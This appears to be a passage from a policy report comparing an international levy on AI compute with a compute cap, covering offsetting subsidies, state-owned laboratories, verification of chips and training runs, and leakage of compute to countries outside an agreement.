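A state has a strong incentive to cancel the levy with subsidies, since Weitzman's countervailing force gives it a reason to vote for a strict rule but not to follow it. In the earlier example, ten identical states all vote for a common price of 10, though each would choose only 1 for itself. Once the others have committed, a state still gains only 1 from each unit of its own restraint, so it does best by subsidizing its developers by 9, which brings the net price back to 1. If all ten states do this,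 each gains 9.5 instead of 50, the same as if they had never signed.

Copeland finds the same incentive in a model of two trading countries. Let γ be the carbon tax a country would choose for itself, and τ the higher tax it has agreed to. A small subsidy to an industry that does not trade abroad makes the country better off by about τ − γ for each extra ton emitted. The subsidy also distorts production, but the loss from this is close to zero while the subsidy is small, so a small enough subsidy always makes the country better off. A subsidy to an export industry may not, because it lowers the price a large exporter gets for its goods.

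Negotiators who expect offsetting could agree on a higher levy to make up for it. If governments cancel a share k of the difference between τ and γ, the net levy is

τ − k(τ − γ)

and the levy needed to reach a net target T is

τ = γ + (T − γ) / (1 − k)

Copeland's result for the best carbon tax has this form. Suppose a state would charge $0.20 per chip-hour on its own, and the agreement aims for an effective charge of $1.00. If the state uses subsidies to cancel half of the gap between the agreed levy and its own charge, the levy must be $1.80. If it cancels 90% of the gap, the levy must be $8.20, and if it cancels all of it, no levy is high enough. Because the share cancelled, k, differs between countries, each would need its own rate, and the parties would lose the advantage of negotiating over a single number.

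No common carbon tax exists, so the nearest evidence comes from trade agreements. Copeland cites two studies in which governments that had lowered their tariffs protected some of the same industries by other means. This shows that governments do offset what they agree to, but not how much of an AI levy they would cancel.

Subsidies cannot cancel an enforced cap, because they do not make forbidden compute legal. Under a per-run ceiling, however, they could still pay for more runs below the limit.

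### Counting subsidies against the levy

One reply is that countries should commit to an average net price instead of a particular tax. Cramton and Stoft's 2009 paper *Global Carbon Pricing*, which shares its title with the 2017 book, proposed that each country collect carbon revenue equal to the agreed price times its emissions. A country that collected too little would pay a penalty of perhaps 10% of the missing revenue. Subsidies evidently count against the price, because Cramton and Stoft argue that even a target price of zero would cut emissions by ending fossil-fuel subsidies. By this measure, *History of Flexible Global Carbon Pricing* puts the carbon price on petrol below minus $100 a ton in countries that subsidize it heavily.

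Under such a rule, the state with a net levy of $0.30 would be $0.70 short and owe a penalty of $0.07 per chip-hour. That is probably too little to deter it, so an AI agreement would need a much higher penalty.

Someone would also have to check each country's accounts. Cramton and colleagues would treat any country that refuses to let auditors see its accounts as non-compliant, whatever revenue it claims. They point out that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies already conduct similar audits, and that anyone can see the price of petrol at the pump. AI compute has fewer public prices, because large developers often own their chips or rent them under private contracts.

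Even accurate accounts might not be enough, because the test covers only charges and subsidies on fuel. In Copeland's model, governments subsidize the goods that factories make, so a country could tax coal in full and give the money to the steelworks that burn it. In the book edited by Cramton and colleagues, the economists Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole also expect governments to undo a carbon tax through transfers that outsiders cannot easily trace. This is one reason they prefer tradable permits, while the other contributors favour a minimum price.

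The parties would also have to decide how to treat subsidies that existed before the agreement. Ian Parry, in a chapter for Cramton and colleagues, combines each country's energy taxes and subsidies into an "effective carbon price". In 2010 this price was over $40 a ton in France but under $10 in most of the other countries he assessed. He suggests that countries raise it by an agreed amount rather than to a common level.

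Suppose the agreed levy is $1.00 per chip-hour, and a state already subsidizes compute by $0.40 per chip-hour. If every subsidy counts, the state must charge $1.40 or end the subsidy. If only changes since the baseline year count, it can charge $1.00 and keep the subsidy, which leaves a net levy of $0.60. The second rule is easier for that state to accept, but it rewards governments for introducing subsidies before the baseline year.

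### Which AI subsidies could auditors see?

Governments already support AI computing in many ways. Many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. China subsidizes its chip makers, and some Chinese cities give companies vouchers toward renting computing power. Other governments invest in public computing centres, and some data centres get discounted electricity. How far such a programme would cancel a levy depends on how much it lowers the cost of each chip-hour, so the programme's total cost is a poor guide.

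The table gives rough values for an H100 at the 2025 price of about $31,000. It assumes that the chip runs continuously for four years, which makes its cost $0.89 an hour, and that it draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The subsidy rates are invented.

| Support | Value per chip-hour | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from a 6% sales tax | $0.05 | Estimates of lost tax revenue, if the government publishes them |
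| Electricity at 5 cents less per kilowatt-hour | $0.07 | Power contracts and other customers' bills |
| Grant for a third of the chip's price | $0.30 | The government budget |
| Voucher for half of a $2 hourly rent | $1.00 | The government budget |

The tax exemption and the cheap electricity together cancel only $0.12 of a $1.00 levy. A government that offered both would still have to pay about two-thirds of the chip's price to return $0.70. But a generous voucher could cancel the levy by itself. The subsidies that matter most are therefore among the easier ones to find, at least in countries that publish detailed budgets.

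A high levy would also be harder to cancel discreetly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figures imply that an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the floor rate used earlier, $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, would come to $3.60 per chip-hour. A state that gave developers free chips would cancel only a quarter of that.

Other forms of support are harder to detect or to measure:

- When a regulator lets data centres pay less for electricity and other customers pay more, the subsidy never appears in the budget.
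- A government can overpay for AI services, and an auditor may have no comparable contract from which to work out a fair price.
- Subsidies to chip makers can lower prices for foreign buyers too, so the parties would have to decide whose levy they offset.

Even a tax exemption may not amount to a subsidy. European governments routinely refund value-added tax on business equipment, so an American sales-tax exemption may only give data centres the same treatment they would get in Europe. The parties would need common rules for such cases before anyone could calculate a net levy.

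### When the state owns the laboratory

Fiscal offsetting is hardest to prevent when a state owns or funds the laboratory, because the government both pays the levy and receives it.

Suppose a state laboratory has a compute budget of $200 million and each chip-hour costs $2, so it can use 100 million chip-hours. A levy of $1 per chip-hour raises the cost to $3. If the government leaves the budget unchanged, the laboratory can afford only about 67 million chip-hours, so the levy reduces its compute use. But if the government raises the budget to $300 million, the laboratory uses as much compute as before. It pays $100 million in levies to the treasury, which offsets the budget increase and makes the net levy zero.

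An auditor might see a laboratory's larger budget and still be unable to call the increase a subsidy, because the government can claim it would have spent the money anyway. The claim would often be plausible, since a laboratory needs a bigger budget every year to keep up with its rivals, with or without a levy. Project credits under the Kyoto Protocol raised the same doubt, because it was hard to tell whether a project would have gone ahead without them.

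A government can do much the same for a private developer by paying it more for a research contract. If the contract is military, the budget may also be secret, and rivalry with other states gives the government another motive. A levy whose revenue stays in the country is therefore most effective against companies that have to earn the money they spend on compute. If one party's developers are mostly private and another's are mostly public, the same rate could restrain the first party much more than the second.

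### Remedies and what they cost

The parties could ban specific subsidies, such as vouchers for training runs above the levy's threshold. Such a narrow ban would still let governments support most university research. But Copeland warns that governments would switch to other subsidies, and that only limits on all domestic policy would close every loophole. A ban broad enough to work would take away much of a government's control over industrial policy and energy prices. In the United States, the federal government might also have to overrule tax exemptions granted by states.

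Existing trade rules would do little to stop a state from cancelling the levy with subsidies. The World Trade Organization prohibits export subsidies and lets countries respond to them with countervailing duties, extra charges on the subsidized imports. Copeland finds that these duties make it less attractive to offset a carbon tax with subsidies, but that the subsidized industry still expands. The duties also apply only to imports, so other countries could not charge them on a model that a developer trains at home for its own use.

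Outside auditors would need access to budgets, power contracts and government purchases, including some that companies and armed forces want to keep secret. Someone would also have to act on the findings. In an ordinary trade dispute, the country that loses sales has a good reason to complain. But Copeland notes that the whole world shares the harm when a country offsets a carbon tax, so each country would rather let another start the dispute. Catastrophic AI risk is also shared, so countries would have the same reason to leave the complaint to others.

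Sending the revenue abroad is the remedy that deals best with state laboratories. Copeland describes a 1992 proposal by Hoel for an international agency that would charge each country for its total emissions and return the money by a fixed formula. A government could still subsidize its companies, but it would pay the agency for every extra ton they emitted.

In the ten-state example, suppose a fund charges each state 10 for every unit of restraint it fails to provide, and divides the revenue equally. A state that gives up one unit of restraint pays 10, gets 1 back and suffers 1 in harm. Its net loss is 10, which equals the harm to the whole world, so it no longer gains by cancelling the levy.

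The refunds would be difficult to negotiate. If they were proportional to each state's share of compute, the United States would get back 72 cents of every extra dollar it paid, and the fund would barely restrain it. If they were proportional to population, it would get back only about 4 cents. But if the levy raised $2.7 billion a year, as in the earlier example, and the United States paid 72% of it, the country would then send about $1.8 billion a year to other countries.

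Each state could instead receive a fixed sum, however much it paid in. This would keep the full levy on every extra chip-hour and avoid large transfers. But at a levy of $1.00 per chip-hour, a guaranteed refund of $500 million is worth as much as 500 million free chip-hours. States would have to bargain over refunds as they would over national quotas, the dispute Cooper and Weitzman wanted to avoid.

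Hoel himself expected political resistance to an international tax collector. The parties could reduce that resistance by putting only part of the revenue into a common fund and spending it on joint inspections or safety research instead of refunds. If the levy were $1.00 per chip-hour and 30% went to the fund, a government could return the other $0.70 to its own laboratory, but each chip-hour would still cost the country at least $0.30.

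## Is a compute cap easier to verify than a levy?

A compute cap is easier to verify than a levy on the same activity, because both require counting compute and a levy also requires checking for subsidies. But whether the rule applies to chips or to training runs matters more. Inspectors could start counting chips today, and a quota or levy on the chips in a country would require little more than that count. A per-run ceiling, or a levy on large training runs, also requires knowing what the chips are used for. Methods for checking this without exposing secrets would take several more years to develop.

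### Why states can check compute at all

Verification is how parties check that the others comply. For AI, it would start with chips, which are easier to track than data or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that tracking electricity would be a poor substitute, because electricity has so many other uses.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the few companies that control chip production. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. A data centre with 10,000 H100s is also easy to notice because it draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs far more cooling equipment than most buildings of its size.

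Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks:

- The owner of the chips has truthfully declared what they are used for.
- The declared uses comply with the rules.
- Known data centres are not doing anything undeclared.
- No hidden group of chips is large enough for a violation.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so strict inspections at known sites achieve little if the state can build another site in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the detailed measures concern known facilities. Fewer deal with tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

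### Registering new chips and finding old ones

Chips are simplest to register at the factory. Inspectors would record each new AI chip and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today because so few factories are involved. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require any factory that inspectors could not track to stop production.

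Registering chips at the factory would not cover those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has located house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the remaining chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Each year without a register adds to the number of chips that investigators will later have to trace.

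Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies work together to find these chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data and whistleblowers. Satellite images would help find the largest sites. A program Joshua Clymer built to search such images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, data centres increasingly look like ordinary commercial buildings.

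A ten-megawatt site could power about 10,000 H100s, which at full speed could perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is about four times the compute used for GPT-4 and 86 times the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but they would miss many sites that could exceed a much lower one.

These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. This is why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. If every new chip goes to a known place, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the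 agreement begins.

### Inspecting sites and checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit the data centre, count them and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it is. This would be less intrusive than a visit, but today's chips would need better protection against tampering.

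To enforce a per-run ceiling, inspectors would have to compare what an owner's chips could have done with what the owner says they did, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Counting the chips is not enough, because the same chips can be used to train a model that exceeds the ceiling or to answer customers' questions.

Suppose power meters show that all 10,000 H100s in a data centre were busy for 1,000 hours, a total of 10 million chip-hours. The operator has declared work that adds up to 9.5 million, so 500,000 chip-hours are missing. At 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, that is enough for 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would have to explain the missing chip-hours.

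The operator could also lie about the declared work. Inspectors could test for this by repeating randomly chosen parts of a training run on their own chips and checking whether they get nearly the same result. Researchers are still working on ways to detect records faked to pass such a test.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify what chips are doing, which they call layers. Three are technical:

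- Security features inside the chips could keep a signed record of the work they do.
- Devices on the network could record samples of the data that chips exchange.
- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs of activity, and inspectors would combine the measurements with repeated parts of the declared work.

The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology, and many people usually know about a large AI project. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a secret project could be much smaller, and fewer people will be able to report a violation if AI systems take over more of the research.

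Several imperfect verification methods can be much stronger together than one alone. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all three only 12.5% of the time. The methods are not fully independent, though, because a government that controls a data centre's staff can interfere with both the sensors and the interviews.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a simpler method that doesn't require inspectors to see any code. Chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out only small amounts of text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and severely limit the connections between groups. The chips could still serve users but could not efficiently take part in a large training run.

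### Protecting secrets

States will refuse inspections that reveal too much. To confirm how a company trained a model, inspectors may need its code, its training data and the model itself, which are among its most valuable secrets. Military models would be even more sensitive.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a solution in three steps:

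1. While the chips are working, hardware in the data centre computes a short digital fingerprint of the code and data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint, but anyone who later has the data can confirm that the two match.
2. The developer sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together. Computers there check it against the fingerprint.
3. The computers test whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building. It can be as short as a yes or a no.

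The inspectors may have secrets too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test of a model's knowledge about biological weapons, which may itself contain dangerous information. Developers who knew the questions could also train their models to pass.

Part of this technology already exists. Some recent AI chips support confidential computing, a feature that lets several parties run an agreed program on their data without showing the data to each other. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have used such technology in a demonstration. Harack thinks regulators could now apply this approach widely to commercial models, but he would not trust it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

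Past failures support his caution. Baker and colleagues report several cases in which researchers with small budgets broke the security features of leading chip companies. If a flaw is in the hardware, the only fix may be to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Human inspectors could judge cases that a program cannot, but they can't be made to forget what they have seen. For extreme cases, Harack and colleagues consider having inspectors live and work in isolation for years afterwards, but doubt this would work in most situations.

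### What works today and what needs development

| Step | Available now | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Register new chips | Records and inspections at the few factories | Cheaper and more detailed tracking |
| Find existing chips | Declarations, sales records, satellite images and intelligence | Reliable detection of small or hidden sites (no time estimate) |
| Inspect sites | Counting chips and installing cameras | Tamper-resistant chips that report their location (several years) |
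| Check what the chips do | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Devices added to existing chips (several months to two years) and new features inside chips (several years) |
| Protect secrets | Confidential computing for commercial models | A neutral data centre and protection against major states (a few years) |

Estimates differ on how soon devices outside the chips could be ready. Harack and colleagues think companies might design, build and install them after several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expect that one promising design, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and monitors it, would take up to two years to develop and test before anyone could add it to existing chips. New features inside the chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to design and sell a new generation of chips and wait for it to replace much of the old one.

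Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The effort so far has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for the secure-processor approach in 2024 and expected a further $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. They also wrote that most open technical problems were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. Counting the five years from the date of the estimate would therefore be a mistake.

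A strict cap could start sooner if states accepted serious disruption, because it is much easier to verify that a chip is idle than that it is doing permitted work. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. If they still could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

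### Why a fixed ceiling becomes harder to enforce

Developers can train a model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Inspectors would then have to monitor many smaller data centres and look for connections between them. Most verification plans also leave out consumer graphics chips, although the best are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues.

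The definition of a training run is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the developer uses the best ones to improve it. Producing these answers is inference, the same kind of work as serving customers. An inspector who sees only power use or network traffic may not be able to tell which of these the chips are doing. Limits on the connections between chips would also do less to prevent this kind of training. The parties would have to decide whether compute used to produce training answers counts toward the cap, then check whether answers went to customers or into training.

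Even if everyone obeys the ceiling, progress in algorithms would let developers train more capable models with the same compute. At the rate the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites, the parties would have to lower the ceiling by two-thirds a year to keep models of the same capability out of reach, and each reduction would make the ceiling harder to enforce.

The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and shows how many H100s a developer would need to train an equally capable one in 100 days.

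| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 140 |

Today, the developer would need a data centre large enough for satellites to recognize. In two years, a site too small for satellites to find reliably would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of verification. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would still work at lower thresholds, but would cost more.

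Baker and colleagues suggest that verification could ensure that people understand the newest capabilities and use them for defence before they spread, but do not think it can keep a capability out of reach forever. If defences took longer to prepare, the parties could slow progress by limiting chip production and perhaps large experiments with new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues consider this costly. Research into better algorithms would also be much harder to monitor than chips.

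A levy's rate would also have to change as algorithms improve, but raising it would not by itself require inspectors to find smaller sites. If the levy exempts runs below 10²⁵ FLOP, though, that threshold would have to fall too, and tax authorities would have to measure smaller runs.

### What each rule requires

| Rule | What must be measured | Who could measure it | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
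| National quota on chips | Every AI chip in the country | Chip makers, customs officers and inspectors | The state has more compute than its share |
| Per-run ceiling | The compute behind each model, and any hidden sites large enough for a forbidden run | Inspectors, with monitoring devices in data centres | A forbidden model exists, perhaps unnoticed until someone uses it |
| Levy on all compute | Chip-hours and subsidies | Tax authorities and foreign auditors | Developers pay too little for each chip-hour |
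| Levy on large training runs | The compute in each run, and subsidies | Inspectors, tax authorities and foreign auditors | A developer pays too little, or nothing if it reports one run as several small ones |
| Levy on revenue or tokens | Sales to customers | Tax authorities, using company accounts | The records of sellers and customers disagree, or revenue is lower than expected |

Verifying a quota on chips requires a full inventory, including chips held by small owners, because many small omissions can add up to a large one. But inspectors would not need to know what the chips compute, so the quota would put fewer secrets at risk. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips much less sensitive than information about their use. A levy on chip purchases would have the same advantage. Neither the quota nor the levy would prevent a state from using all its permitted chips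 for one very large training run.

A per-run ceiling needs a less complete inventory. Inspectors could ignore owners with only a few chips, as long as many such owners did not combine them. At larger sites, they would have to know how the owner used the chips. The levy outlined earlier, which charges for compute beyond 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run, requires the same knowledge but is harder to verify than a ceiling at the same level. A ceiling only requires inspectors to establish that a run stayed below the limit, whereas the levy also requires them to measure how far the run exceeded it and what the government paid back.

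Levies on revenue or tokens would be much easier to collect, because tax authorities already audit sales. But auditors can learn little about dangerous training from company accounts, and a model used only internally may not appear in a company's sales. Accounts could still help verify a levy on compute, since invoices for chips, electricity and cloud services should roughly match the compute a company declares. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits only as a supplement to stronger methods, because companies can forge documents. Whistleblower programmes would make forgery riskier.

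Levies also give governments a reason to look for evasion by private companies, because governments keep the money they recover. Under a cap, a government that catches one of its own developers breaking the limit gains no revenue and may lose a valuable model. A levy loses this advantage when the government itself wants the training run to go ahead, so other states could not rely on national tax authorities alone to detect evasion.

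### How much do errors matter?

The best verification argument for the levy is that it can work with imprecise measurements. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year and inspectors can account for 95% of it, leaving 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP unaccounted for. If the levy is $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP on all compute, the operator could avoid at most $160 million of a $3.2 billion bill. The levy would still discourage most of the compute use it was meant to discourage.

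Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same gap could hide a training run 160 times the permitted size. Inspectors would have to account for all but 0.03% of this site's compute to rule out any forbidden run there. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow them to miss about 3%, and a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP about 30%. If developers could combine unexplained compute from several sites, these margins would have to be smaller. A high ceiling is therefore much easier to verify than a low one, but it permits more powerful systems.

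However, the levy's tolerance for errors does not help if the main danger comes from one very large run. Hiding such a run from the tax authority causes the same harm as hiding it from inspectors enforcing a cap. Under the levy, a developer could also do the run legally by paying.

That legal option does make cheating less tempting. Suppose a training run the size of Grok 4's would earn a developer $2 billion after its other costs, and the levy on it is $490 million. Hiding the run would save the developer $490 million under the levy, but would earn it the full $2 billion under a cap that forbids the run. If the penalty for cheating is $5 billion and the developer keeps its earnings even when caught, a 10% chance of detection is enough to make hiding unprofitable under the levy, while the cap needs a chance of at least 40%. A cap therefore needs better detection or higher penalties than a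 levy, especially when the forbidden model would be very valuable.

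## What happens if compute moves to countries outside the agreement?

If an agreement drives AI computing into countries outside it, it loses part of its effect. Climate models suggest that the equivalent shift in emissions usually cancels less than half of the reduction, but for AI even a small share could be enough to train one dangerous system. The parties would therefore need to control who can buy advanced chips, whether they chose a levy or a cap. A levy on large training runs gives developers less reason to leave than a cap does, but the difference would be small once the parties controlled the supply of chips.

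### Measuring leakage

The leakage rate is the extra activity among non-parties (states that have not joined the agreement) divided by the reduction among parties. If the parties cut their compute use by 100 units and non-parties respond by adding 30, the leakage rate is 30%, and world use falls by only 70 units.

Only growth that the agreement causes counts as leakage. Suppose countries outside the agreement would have added 20 units of compute without it but add 50 with it. The leakage is 30 units, not the full 50.

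### How compute could leak

Companies could build new data centres in countries outside the agreement. They would not have to move their existing ones, because most of the compute in use will soon come from new chips. If total compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, chips installed over the next two years will provide about 84% of the total at the end of that period.

The nearest precedent is Bitcoin mining, in which companies run specialized chips to earn newly issued coins. China banned it in 2021. *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that the worldwide network's computing power fell to 57 exahashes per second in late June but recovered to 194 by late December, almost its level before the ban. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that between April and August 2021 the United States' share rose from 16.8%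 to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. These shares rose partly because the total had shrunk, so the total's recovery is better evidence that mining moved.

Some bitcoin miners stayed in China after the 2021 ban. By the end of that year, the country again accounted for about a fifth of the network, and South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (2022) reports that miners had apparently used foreign proxies to hide their location. Compute that seems to have moved abroad may therefore still be at home, evading the rules.

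*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains why the network recovered. The network pays out the same number of new coins regardless of how many miners take part, so when some stop, the others earn more and new miners join. Unless a ban lowers the price of Bitcoin, leakage should eventually reach 100%. Mining equipment is also easy to ship, needs few workers and can run without a grid connection.

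AI training would probably move abroad less readily than Bitcoin mining. It has no equivalent of the fixed sum that Bitcoin pays out to miners, and a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips and a reliable power supply. But Ibañez and colleagues estimate that a ban on mining in a country with clean electricity can raise world emissions, because miners move to countries with dirtier power. A strict AI agreement could similarly move training to countries with weaker safety rules.

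Leakage can also occur through the price of chips. If parties buy fewer chips, the price falls and non-parties buy more. Factories cannot change their output quickly, so at first nearly every chip that the parties give up could go to a non-party that has the electricity to run it. Manufacturers would later build fewer factories, and this leakage would decline.

A developer can also rent compute abroad without moving. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in those countries.

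Finally, trained models can spread. A non-party could train a model the agreement forbids and offer it over the internet, or publish it for anyone to copy. People in member countries would then face the same danger as if a domestic company had trained it.

### How much carbon leaks?

No AI agreement exists from which to measure leakage, but economists have studied carbon leakage for decades. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of permit markets. In the 25 modelling studies with comparable estimates, leakage ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. A negative rate means emissions outside the market also fell, for instance because clean technology spread. Better safety methods could spread from an AI agreement in the same way.

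Leakage was lower in models where the permit market covered more of the world's emissions. Each additional 10% of world emissions covered reduced the estimated leakage rate by almost five percentage points. One study found that leakage from industry losing business to foreign competitors would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts.

Studies of what happened after governments introduced carbon markets found less leakage through trade. The average effect on international trade in goods was close to zero and not statistically significant. But most of these studies cover years in which the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if every company had to pay for its permits.

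The data do show that companies invested more in places without a permit market, even in the case of China's pilot schemes, where the average price was only about $5 a ton. Two of the studies found a stronger effect in industries that can move easily. Data centres are expensive, but delivering their results anywhere costs almost nothing, so the evidence on investment is probably more relevant to AI than the evidence on trade in goods.

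An AI agreement could also cover a much larger share of AI compute than carbon markets cover of emissions. The United States and China have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022, whereas all emissions trading systems together cover about 23% of greenhouse gas emissions. The leakage rate could be low if both countries joined, but if only one did, the other would be the obvious place for compute to move.

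### Why a small leak can matter more for AI

If 5% of the carbon emissions cut under an agreement move to countries outside it, 95% of the benefit remains. The same would be true of compute if each additional unit added the same risk. But if a single system above a certain size could cause a catastrophe, the agreement fails as soon as anyone outside it has enough compute to train a system that large.

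If the parties reduce their compute use by 10²⁸ FLOP a year and the leakage rate is 5%, non-parties gain 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The table shows how much leakage would supply one run of a given size, and how many H100 chips could complete it in 100 days.

| Size of the dangerous run (FLOP) | Leakage rate that would supply it | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.01% | 116 |
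| 10²⁵ | 0.1% | 1,160 |
| 10²⁶ | 1% | 11,600 |
| 10²⁷ | 10% | 116,000 |

These rates assume that all the leaked compute goes into a single run. If it were spread over thousands of companies that run chatbots, a leakage rate of 30% might do little harm. The average rate is a poor guide to the danger, so the parties should focus more on the largest group of chips that any non-party controls.

Countries outside the agreement could also catch up without any leakage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Leakage would shorten these delays. A two-year delay could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare, but it would not be the lasting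 halt that Scher and colleagues want.

### Does a levy or a cap give developers more reason to leave?

A developer will consider moving a training run abroad if the move costs less than complying at home. In the earlier example of a run the size of Grok 4's, the developer would spend up to $490 million to escape the levy, but up to $2 billion to escape a ceiling that forbade the run.

A ceiling therefore creates a stronger incentive to leave, especially for the runs that the parties most want to prevent, but developers whose runs are below the limit have no such incentive. A levy on all compute would affect everyone, including small companies that could easily rent chips abroad. A national quota would have a similar effect once allowances ran short, because companies that could not get one at home would look for compute elsewhere.

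Parties could apply either rule to companies based in their territory, wherever those companies train their models. For a levy, this would work like the top-up rule in the global minimum tax. This approach would prevent companies from escaping either rule by renting a foreign data centre, but not by moving their headquarters. It would also not cover developers that had always been based outside the agreement.

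### Trade penalties and their record

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. It restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. Parties agreed to stop trading these chemicals with non-parties and to stop importing certain products containing them from those countries. A country that stayed out could therefore expect to lose suppliers and customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

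The trade ban was only one reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries also had more time to comply and received money from a common fund, and companies developed affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals. Advanced AI chips have no such substitute, so a state would give up more by joining a strict AI agreement.

The Protocol's parties also considered banning trade in goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and concluded that this was impractical. A trade ban on trained models would be harder to enforce than one on AI chips for a similar reason. Customs officers can identify a chip, as they can the chemicals, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's answers how much compute went into it.

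In 2015, Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, even goods produced with few emissions. The tariff is meant to make joining cheaper than staying out. In his simulations, no stable club formed without a penalty. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region, but at $100 a ton even a 10% tariff attracted few members.

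These simulations suggest that a modest AI levy would need only a small penalty on non-members, while a strict cap would need a severe one because members would give up more. No government has tested this by founding such a club. A tariff works best against countries that depend on trade with the members, and the United States could threaten to retaliate, as it did over the minimum tax.

The European Union chose a narrower measure, a carbon border charge that makes importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the emissions from producing them. It has applied since January 2026, according to *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation*. If producing a ton of foreign steel emits two tons of carbon dioxide, the full charge at the EU's price of $85 a ton would be $170, minus any carbon price the producer had already paid at home. The charge does not yet include a rebate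 for European exporters, who can still lose customers abroad to competitors that pay no carbon price.

According to Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025) in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, carbon border charges can protect domestic companies from unfair competition, reduce leakage and encourage other countries to tax carbon. The main concern is that they may hurt poorer trading partners. IISD's *The State of Border Carbon Adjustments 2026* (2026) finds that the effects on trade are moderate overall but uneven. Only a few other countries, such as the United Kingdom, are introducing similar charges.

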